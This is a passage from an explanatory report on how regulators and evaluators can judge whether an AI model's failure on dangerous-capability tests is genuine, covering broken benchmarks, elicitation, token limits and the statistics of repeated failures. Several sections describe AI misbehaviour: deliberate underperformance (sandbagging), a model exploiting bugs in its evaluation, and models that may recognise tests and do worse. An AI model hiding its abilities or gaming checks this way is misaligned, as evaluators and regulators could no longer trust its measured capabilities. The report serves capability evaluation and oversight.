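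Goemans and colleagues list ways their own argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the evaluators may not know the easiest one. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly. Nobody can test in advance for a new kind of attack, so the template relies on monitoring the model after release and withdrawing it if necessary, but withdrawal is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

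Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the reasons for those assumptions, and development of high-risk systems would stop unless the assumptions held with very high probability. They also believe that several of the assumptions can't currently be justified for models acting on their own, so their rule could halt a project even when its model had failed every test. A regulator could require disclosure without the halt and still learn whether a developer had considered other routes to the harm, which it can't learn from a score alone.

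### Distance from the threshold

Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety, a gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Simplified tests are well suited to showing this gap. A model that fails to attack a real network might be one small improvement away from success. If it also fails when testers tell it where the flaw is, it is probably much further from success, so a somewhat better prompt or tool after release is less likely to make it dangerous.

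*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to write, calls an inability argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold for danger. Close to the threshold, more depends on whether the test represents the real risk, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is hiding its ability.

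For example, suppose experts have set a danger threshold at a score of 50%, and the test understates what attackers could get from a model by 15 percentage points. A model that scores 10% is really at 25%, still below the threshold, but a model that scores 45% is really at 60%, so a regulator who clears it has cleared a dangerous model. A summary that reports only that both models failed to reach the threshold leaves out the most important information, which is how far below it each one scored.

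The margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but weak for very capable systems. They reason that a model that could automate half the cognitive work in a large economy, by value, would probably also have some dangerous capabilities.

Until recently, developers relied heavily on the argument without stating it. In Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR says AI companies implicitly used low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models. The article also quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris's prediction that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

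### Where developers could still argue inability in 2026

By late 2026 the prediction had largely come true for cyberattacks, but only partly for biological weapons and AI research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could create unprecedented new ones. Developers can argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities only for a level it has not reached.

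The levels below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra card, and the November card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical | High | Below High |
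| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical | High | High |

OpenAI treated all of its July models as High in cybersecurity and biology, even Luna, the fastest and cheapest, so it could no longer argue that they were too weak to add to existing dangers in either area.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early results for Astra meant the company could no longer rule out a Critical capability in cybersecurity. Although OpenAI had not yet shown that the model had such a capability, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It treated losing the argument that the model was incapable as reason enough to act. This was the right approach, because a regulator who waits for proof of danger lets the developer keep relying on an argument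 that no longer holds.

By September OpenAI had proof that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser without expert guidance. Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release. In tests by the security company Irregular, however, it made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Those failures could not restore the argument that Astra was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities, since a model can fail the hardest tasks and still be very dangerous.

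In biology, OpenAI could still argue that its models fell short of Critical, but the tests behind that argument differ from HonestCyberEval. In one, a model must predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, and a lower score is better. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 9.40, and Astra scored 13.13. In an older test, a model must predict which of five designed proteins will bind to a target. The threshold was 30%, and Astra scored 0%.

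OpenAI retired the protein test, partly because a label in the test files revealed that only one of the five proteins was a true binder. That hint made the test easier, so it can't explain why a model failed. The larger problem is that these are difficult specialist tasks, and OpenAI says only that predicting protein binding "may be a proxy" for some dangerous design skills. A model could fail them and still be dangerous, so they are more like the hard test in the earlier example than the easy screen.

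Outside testers disagreed about the next model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump in ability. Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements, and suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them.

Anthropic's remaining argument about weapons is similarly narrow. The company accepts that its strongest models have what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning they could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It argues that these models fall short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Mythos 5. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the earlier release's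 biological safeguards on the public version of that model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026 and that the judgement depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

The argument is stronger for AI research. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and it later judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below them too. Such statements can be compared over time only if the threshold has stayed the same, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and new weapons.

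That report also uses models' inability as evidence in its case about models that might act against their developers' wishes, where other routes to harm are hardest to exclude. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The other claims address, among other things, how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage, so the case does not depend on inability alone. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

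## Checking that a failure is real

An inability argument is unsound if the model could have done the proxy task. A regulator who receives a low score therefore needs to know why the model failed.

Evaluators can learn much about whether a failure is real from the transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results it got back. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix and doesn't reflect a limit of the model, and "real" if it has no obvious fix. METR also warns that evaluators who wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious will overestimate the model. It makes sense to start with the causes that are easiest to check, which are usually problems with the test.

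### Broken tasks

No model can honestly pass a task that is impossible or whose scoring rejects correct answers. OpenAI found many such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it had helped to clean up in 2024. In each task, the model must repair real software, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

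In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the task description never mentioned that name. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would have failed.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, were flawed. The best models were failing about 19% of the benchmark at the time, so flawed tasks could have accounted for most of their failures.

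OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Not all of the broken tasks are impossible, since some have tests that are too lenient. But if 30 of 100 tasks were impossible, a model that solved 35 would have solved half of the solvable tasks.

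A reviewer should suspect a broken task when strong models all fail it, or when a transcript contains a working solution that the scoring rejected. The simplest check is to run a known solution through the scoring before testing any model. This is easy for HonestCyberEval's 14 flaws, because the competition's organisers published a working input for each one. But a known solution won't expose tests like the one that required "get_annotation", because programmers wrote those tests around that solution. To catch them, someone has to solve the task from its description alone.

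### Lost answers and refusals

A model can also solve a task and get no credit because the testing software misreads its answer. Ristea and Mavroudis had this problem while building HonestCyberEval. Their software had to extract the attack input from each reply, but the format of the replies varied between models and even within a single model. For example, a polite opening line before a web request can make the request invalid. They solved the problem for most models by having the model submit its input through a tool. A reviewer can find such failures by checking a sample of failed runs for correct answers.

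Instructions can cause failures as well. HonestCyberEval's prompt discouraged long inputs, which may have stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from triggering the flaw that needed a very long web address. Claude wrote the right kind of address but made it only about 250 characters long, while o1-preview wrote about 6,800 characters and triggered the flaw. Claude may have failed to identify the length needed, or it may have been following the instruction. Running the task again without the instruction would help show which.

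Claude 3.5 Sonnet came even closer on another flaw. It wrote the right request but sent it to a page that didn't exist on the server. The same request to the home page would have worked, and a person with a little experience might have corrected the address in seconds. A regulator worried about misuse by people should find little reassurance in failures that the user could easily fix.

Open refusals are easy to spot in a transcript. Ristea and Mavroudis worded their prompts to avoid them, but o1-preview still refused some requests with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request". It later solved tasks it had refused. If the benchmark had allowed only one attempt per task, o1-preview, its best-performing model, would probably have looked weaker than it was.

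To find out whether a model that refuses a task could do it, evaluators can test a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, with its safety filters switched off. This is better than asking again, because a model may refuse every time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also recommend letting evaluators see the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which can help to show whether the model declined the task, held back or got stuck. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought.

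Cheating also made Sol's results hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, METR caught Sol exploiting bugs in the evaluation more often than any public model it had tested before. METR was measuring Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The lower one may be too low, because Sol might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly even though it cheated on them.

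### Tools and attempts

A test can miss much of what a model can do if it gives the model too few tools and too little room to reason. The Naptime project greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws without changing the model. The original test, from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, gave the model a program's source code and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. In Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, let the model reason at length, take up to 16 steps per attempt, and use a code browser, a debugger and a way to run short programs.

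They also repeated the original test with more attempts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of better tools:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
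| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo looked equally weak, even after 20 attempts. All their successes were partial solutions worth half a point, which a model could get by varying the length of its answer. Only the tests with Naptime showed that one model could do the task and the other mostly could not.

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure may have been partly due to the prompt, which never told the models that they had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve as well.

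Meta's researchers had concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Glazunov and Brand largely agreed about the practical danger in 2024, because finding the right place to look in a large system is much harder than solving these small exercises. But the low scores were weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Computing time

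Tools have improved since 2024, and a more common limit now is how much text a model may process before the test stops. Evaluators count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of raising the limit. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when a run grew too long for a model to process at once, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right.

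| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

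The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The gains in programming were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. But HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, and raising it more than 600-fold still changed almost nothing, which suggests that more computing time doesn't help with every kind of task.

Raising the token limit helps models a great deal with cyberattacks. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. In its *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the strongest models, the same change raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

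Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a regulator cares about most. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could do in a minute and millions on one that would take a person an hour. A simulated attack called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

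An attacker can afford the higher limits. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Evaluators pay more in total because they run many tasks several times, but an attacker may need only one success.

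A reviewer can check whether the token limit caused a failure by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the success rate rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

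A failure is more likely to be real if the model stops improving even when it has tokens left to use. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools might have produced further gains.

Letting a model submit several answers also raised its scores on all five benchmarks in the table, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. A run counted as a success if any submitted answer was correct, which is too generous if the user couldn't tell which one that was. An attacker trying to crash a server can see whether it crashed, while someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may not find the error for weeks. Evaluators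 should give the model the feedback an attacker would have.

### Further training

Even with better tools and more computing time, a model may not show an ability that it hasn't learned to apply to the task. Evaluators can then fine-tune the model (train it further on examples) and test it on similar tasks it hasn't seen. According to Charnock and colleagues, fine-tuning on custom data gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's capabilities.

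This kind of false failure is hard to recognise from a transcript because the model really cannot do the task in its current state. One clue is that the model handles the separate parts of a task well but keeps making the same avoidable mistake when combining them. In practice, a reviewer mostly has to check whether anyone tried further training, and how much.

A pass after further training may not show what the model could do before, because the training might have taught it something new. This often doesn't matter to a regulator worried about misuse. If an attacker could carry out the same training, the result is part of the risk whether the training revealed an ability or created one. Attackers can do this whenever the model's weights are public, and some companies also let customers fine-tune models on their servers. If the weights are secure and customers can't fine-tune the model, a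 fail without further training is easier to accept.

Outside evaluators often can't make this check, because developers usually let them only send prompts and read the output.

### Deliberate underperformance

The hardest false failure to detect is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an evaluator who sees only a model's behaviour can't detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, because both models would give the same answer to every question. More prompting or harder questions won't help as long as the imitation continues. Evaluators who rely on behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model cooperated in order to conclude that it lacks an ability.

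Mahran's proof concerns a model that imitates a weaker one perfectly. It doesn't show that a real model could work out the weaker model's answer to every question, and an imperfect imitation may leave traces. Further training can also bring out abilities that a model has hidden, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it treats the retrained model as a different one. Evaluators can look for other evidence in the model's chain of thought or its internal workings, although these methods can miss things too.

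Current evidence doesn't give a usable estimate of how often models underperform deliberately. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for this behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that in one test the model tried to work out what the evaluators wanted to measure and adapt to it, but was completely wrong about their purpose in about 70% of those samples. That figure measures how often the model guessed wrong, not how often it hid an ability. Mowshowitz's suspicion that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on biology tests it recognised is not a measurement either. Even a careful count of known cases would be too low, because it would miss models that hid an ability successfully.

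The ordinary causes of failure are well documented and have left much clearer evidence than deliberate failure has, so a regulator doesn't have to assume that every failure is deliberate. But the developer should have to explain why it believes the model was trying. That explanation needs to be stronger if the transcripts contain signs that the model recognised the test, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently for a real attacker.

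### How long a failure lasts

A real failure can still go out of date quickly. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and o3-mini on 31 January 2025. In HonestCyberEval, o1-mini triggered one of the 14 flaws and o3-mini triggered ten. Both were small, cheap models, and the whole benchmark cost slightly less to run on o3-mini ($8.47) than on o1-mini ($10.06). The finding about o1-mini was still true, but it had become a poor guide to what a cheap OpenAI model could do.

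AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the strongest models on cyber tasks, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the time horizon is now 30 minutes and the easiest dangerous task takes an expert two hours, then at that rate models would reach two hours in a little over nine months. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast. The trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper when AISI allows 50 million tokens, so an estimate based on the lower limit could leave a regulator with too little time.

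Progress is also uneven. The full version of o1 triggered nine of the HonestCyberEval flaws, four fewer than o1-preview, which it replaced. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A regulator therefore can't assume that a new model will pass or fail a particular task because an older model did.

A failed evaluation can become outdated even if the model stays the same. GPT-4 Turbo showed abilities with Naptime that its first testers had missed, and falling prices let attackers afford longer runs each year. Users may also fine-tune a model after release. Retesting is therefore reasonable when someone publishes much better tools for a model, when its developer begins to offer fine-tuning, or when running it becomes much cheaper. If the developer plans to publish the weights, any test of a fine-tuned version should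 come before release.

Regulators who rely on academic studies face a longer delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. It compared the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and papers were falling further behind by about 4 points a year.

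Many of the test dates in that calculation are estimates, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated their test dates. Among 746 papers that did, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the larger figure may overstate the delay. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, and some of the failures might well persist.

Their findings about wording may matter more to a regulator. Slightly over half of the abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers had tested particular models. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported in the full text whether it was on. A reader who sees that "AI cannot do" something needs to know which model failed, when, and with what settings, but papers often omit this information.

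### What a report has to disclose

A regulator can check a failure only if the developer's report contains enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They observe that reports often don't make clear whether a low score reflects the model's limits, poor elicitation or safeguards that were still switched on.

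To make a failure checkable under the standard, a report has to give:

- the exact version of the model, and the safeguards active during the test
- the number and type of tasks, the scoring method and the checks on its quality
- the elicitation methods, in enough detail for others to judge them
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result, which depends on how many attempts the model had
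- the score that would rule a dangerous capability out, and the evidence that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong

AISI would add the limits on tokens, steps, cost and time. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. The standard grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer could score well by fully describing a bad test.

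Company reports from 2025 show why these details matter. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from an older Claude model on the same part. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, but readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from weaker elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. OpenAI reported that Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises and still concluded that the system's cyber capabilities were not dangerous, without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. In each case, the published score was hard to interpret without information that the company had and its readers didn't, though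 these examples don't establish how common such problems are.

Disclosure has limits because readers can't rerun a test from a description, though outside evaluators can rerun it if they have suitable access and enough time. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators send prompts, read the output and receive basic information about the model. The middle level also lets them fine-tune the model and see some of its internal calculations. The highest gives them full access to its internals and detailed information about its training and the developer's own tests. Only the upper two levels allow the check for abilities that further training would bring out.

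Evaluators who have little time may find that a model fails without finding out why. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR had around ten days with OpenAI's o1 and couldn't confidently set an upper bound on the model's abilities, partly because many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

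Deeper access can also come with conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. This arrangement gave METR material it needed to investigate failures, but it also let OpenAI influence what the public learned about them. The EU AI Office can request access by law, so it has less need to accept such terms.

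## How many failed attempts are enough

A model can have an ability and still fail a sound test of it while trying its best. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and the transcripts will show nothing wrong with the test. A regulator therefore needs to know how many attempts the model failed and what success rate those failures rule out.

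### What a run of failures leaves open

Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding at every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest value that remains, called the 95% upper bound:

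upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

A model that failed all 14 tasks in HonestCyberEval could still have a true success rate of up to 19% on tasks of that kind (the shortcut gives 21%). No model did that badly. The weakest, o1-mini, triggered one flaw, and its upper bound is the value of p at which one success or none has a 5% probability:

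(1 − p)^14 + 14p(1 − p)^13 = 0.05, so p is about 30%.

The model's score looked like a convincing fail, but 14 tasks are too few to show that it could trigger almost no such flaws. If a model fails 520 independent attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is much lower, at 0.57%.

The best guess for o1-mini's true rate is still one in 14, or 7%, rather than the bound. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on the regulator's estimate before the test.

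Evaluators often use a different formula, which is unreliable when a model fails nearly every attempt. It puts the standard error at √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed success rate. If s is 0, the error is also 0, as if 14 failures proved that the model could never succeed. For o1-mini, the usual range of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from −6% to 21%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It favors Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which stay between 0% and 100%. The exact method used above is also valid but tends to give slightly wider ranges than necessary.

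Low success rates still matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Those 100 attempts would cost around $1,000 at AISI's average for longer hacking runs.

An evaluator who sees n failures and no successes can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker who makes n attempts will succeed at least once. To rule out a chance above 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make.

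Evaluators can sometimes learn more from each failure by measuring how close the model came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would give dangerous chemical or biological instructions in reply to each of several hundred requests, even when it had not actually given them. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works well for short answers, whose probabilities a developer can calculate directly, but would be hard to apply to an attack that takes hours.

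### Testing against a threshold

A regulator can turn the upper bound into a decision by choosing a threshold, the success rate at which the capability would be dangerous. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sets this up as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever says the capability is absent. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and drops that assumption only if the observed results would be very unlikely under it.

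With a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold, a test with no successes needs this many failures:

| Threshold success rate | Failed attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Kaur gives the same figures for rates of 1% and 0.1% and calls the error "false certification". A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing none in 520 prompts.

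The table also shows why a few failures can be enough on an easy screen, where the threshold is high. On a hard task that even a dangerous model completes only once in 100 attempts, evaluators need 299 failures. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 299 runs at that price would cost about $50,000.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) suggest an even stricter standard in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. Under it, a developer could argue that its model can't manipulate people if it had 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task. That takes 4,603 failures in a row on each task. The researchers also say that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so few developers could meet this standard just by repeating tests.

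A test with too few attempts is also likely to hold back harmless models. A test's statistical power is the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a harmless model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, perhaps by luck. The model has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts, so a rule that allows none has a power of only 74%. If the evaluator instead runs 473 attempts and allows one success, the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold is still 5%, but the power rises to 92%.

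Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every attempt. They find that it needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average if the capability is absent. In the example above, the evaluator tracks the likelihood ratio between a 1% and a 0.1% success rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. The evaluator clears the model when the ratio falls to 0.05. A model that never succeeds reaches this threshold after 332 attempts, 30% fewer than the fixed plan of 473. Each success adds about 254 failures to the number required.

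The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because someone who discards every series that contains a success and starts again will eventually get 299 failures in a row from a model that succeeds 1% of the time. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn that constantly checking the results also invalidates ordinary significance tests, since an evaluator who waits long enough will always find a moment when the result looks significant. They developed tests that remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops or how the evaluator picks the next case, as long as every result counts.

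Testing many capabilities raises the chance of error. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 separate capabilities, an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk on each has a 64% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, so at a 1% threshold each capability requires 597 failures instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe the Simes correction, which is less strict. A regulator who clears a model only if it fails every test doesn't need either correction, because a model with even one dangerous capability still has at most a 5% chance of failing that capability's test. The corrections matter when a developer makes a separate claim about each capability.

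Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the negative claims that accompanied them. The low scores may still be accurate, but the evaluations included too few trials to establish that.

AISI's tests show how little a few attempts can establish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first version also had ten attempts, as it did on The Last Ones, its failures were consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer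 one would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in ten. The Cooling Tower results alone therefore could not show that the newer version was stronger, though AISI had other signs that it was, including six completions of The Last Ones instead of three.

### A clean result against a single success

In Kaur's comparison of an unsafe model with one that produces harmful output half as often, a clean result (no harmful outputs) and a result with exactly one harmful output are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's rate is about 0.69 divided by the number of prompts, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate, and the single harmful output is stronger below it. For example, at a rate of one in 10,000, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which is almost no evidence, while a single harmful output has a ratio of 1.95.

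Kaur estimates that if unsafe models produce harmful output less than about 0.0014% of the time, even 100,000 prompts without such output could not halve the odds that a model is unsafe. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur's sample sizes and upper bounds also apply to capability tests, because they depend only on counting independent trials, but the relative strength of the evidence from a clean result and a single success changes. An acceptable model in Kaur's comparison still produces some harmful output, whereas a model that lacks a capability may never succeed at all. If a capable model would succeed 1% of the time, 520 failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.005 for a capable model against one that never succeeds, compared with 0.07 in Kaur's comparison. A single genuine success is even stronger evidence, because it proves that the model can do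 the task at least occasionally. An evaluator who records 519 failures and one success should therefore investigate the success before reporting a rate of 0.2%.

Evaluators testing for a capability can't count refusals among the n failures, although refusals are good results in a test for harmful outputs.

### Positive controls

All these calculations require an estimate of how often a capable model would pass. Evaluators can get one by giving the same test to a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. If the control fails too, the test can't detect the capability, and any number of failures by other models means little. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often these models pass their tests.

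A test that sharply separates capable models from incapable ones needs few repetitions. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign draws no harmful output, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without harmful output, when unsafe models produce it once in 1,000 prompts.

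The newer models' runs on Zero Energy served as positive controls for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI did not describe them that way. Sol failed every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Their success makes it unlikely that Sol failed because the task was impossible or the scoring was broken. The formula for the upper bound can also give a lower bound, and 12 successes out of 12 put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate at 78% or more. A model that good would fail twice in a row less than 5% of the time, so even two failures are strong evidence that Sol was weaker.

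Sol's failures are not strong evidence that it was harmless, because a model much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra could still be dangerous. The most useful control is therefore a model that is only just capable enough to cause concern. If a dangerous model might succeed in only 10% of attempts, evaluators need 29 independent failures and no successes to rule out that success rate with 95% confidence.

A control's results apply only to the version of the test it was run on. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let models reach protected parts of Zero Energy without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to fix this, but the Astra models' record won't show how often a capable model can beat the corrected network. Kaur notes that if the tested model recognises the test and holds back, its failures are also weaker evidence of inability than the control's record suggests.

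### Attempts that are not independent

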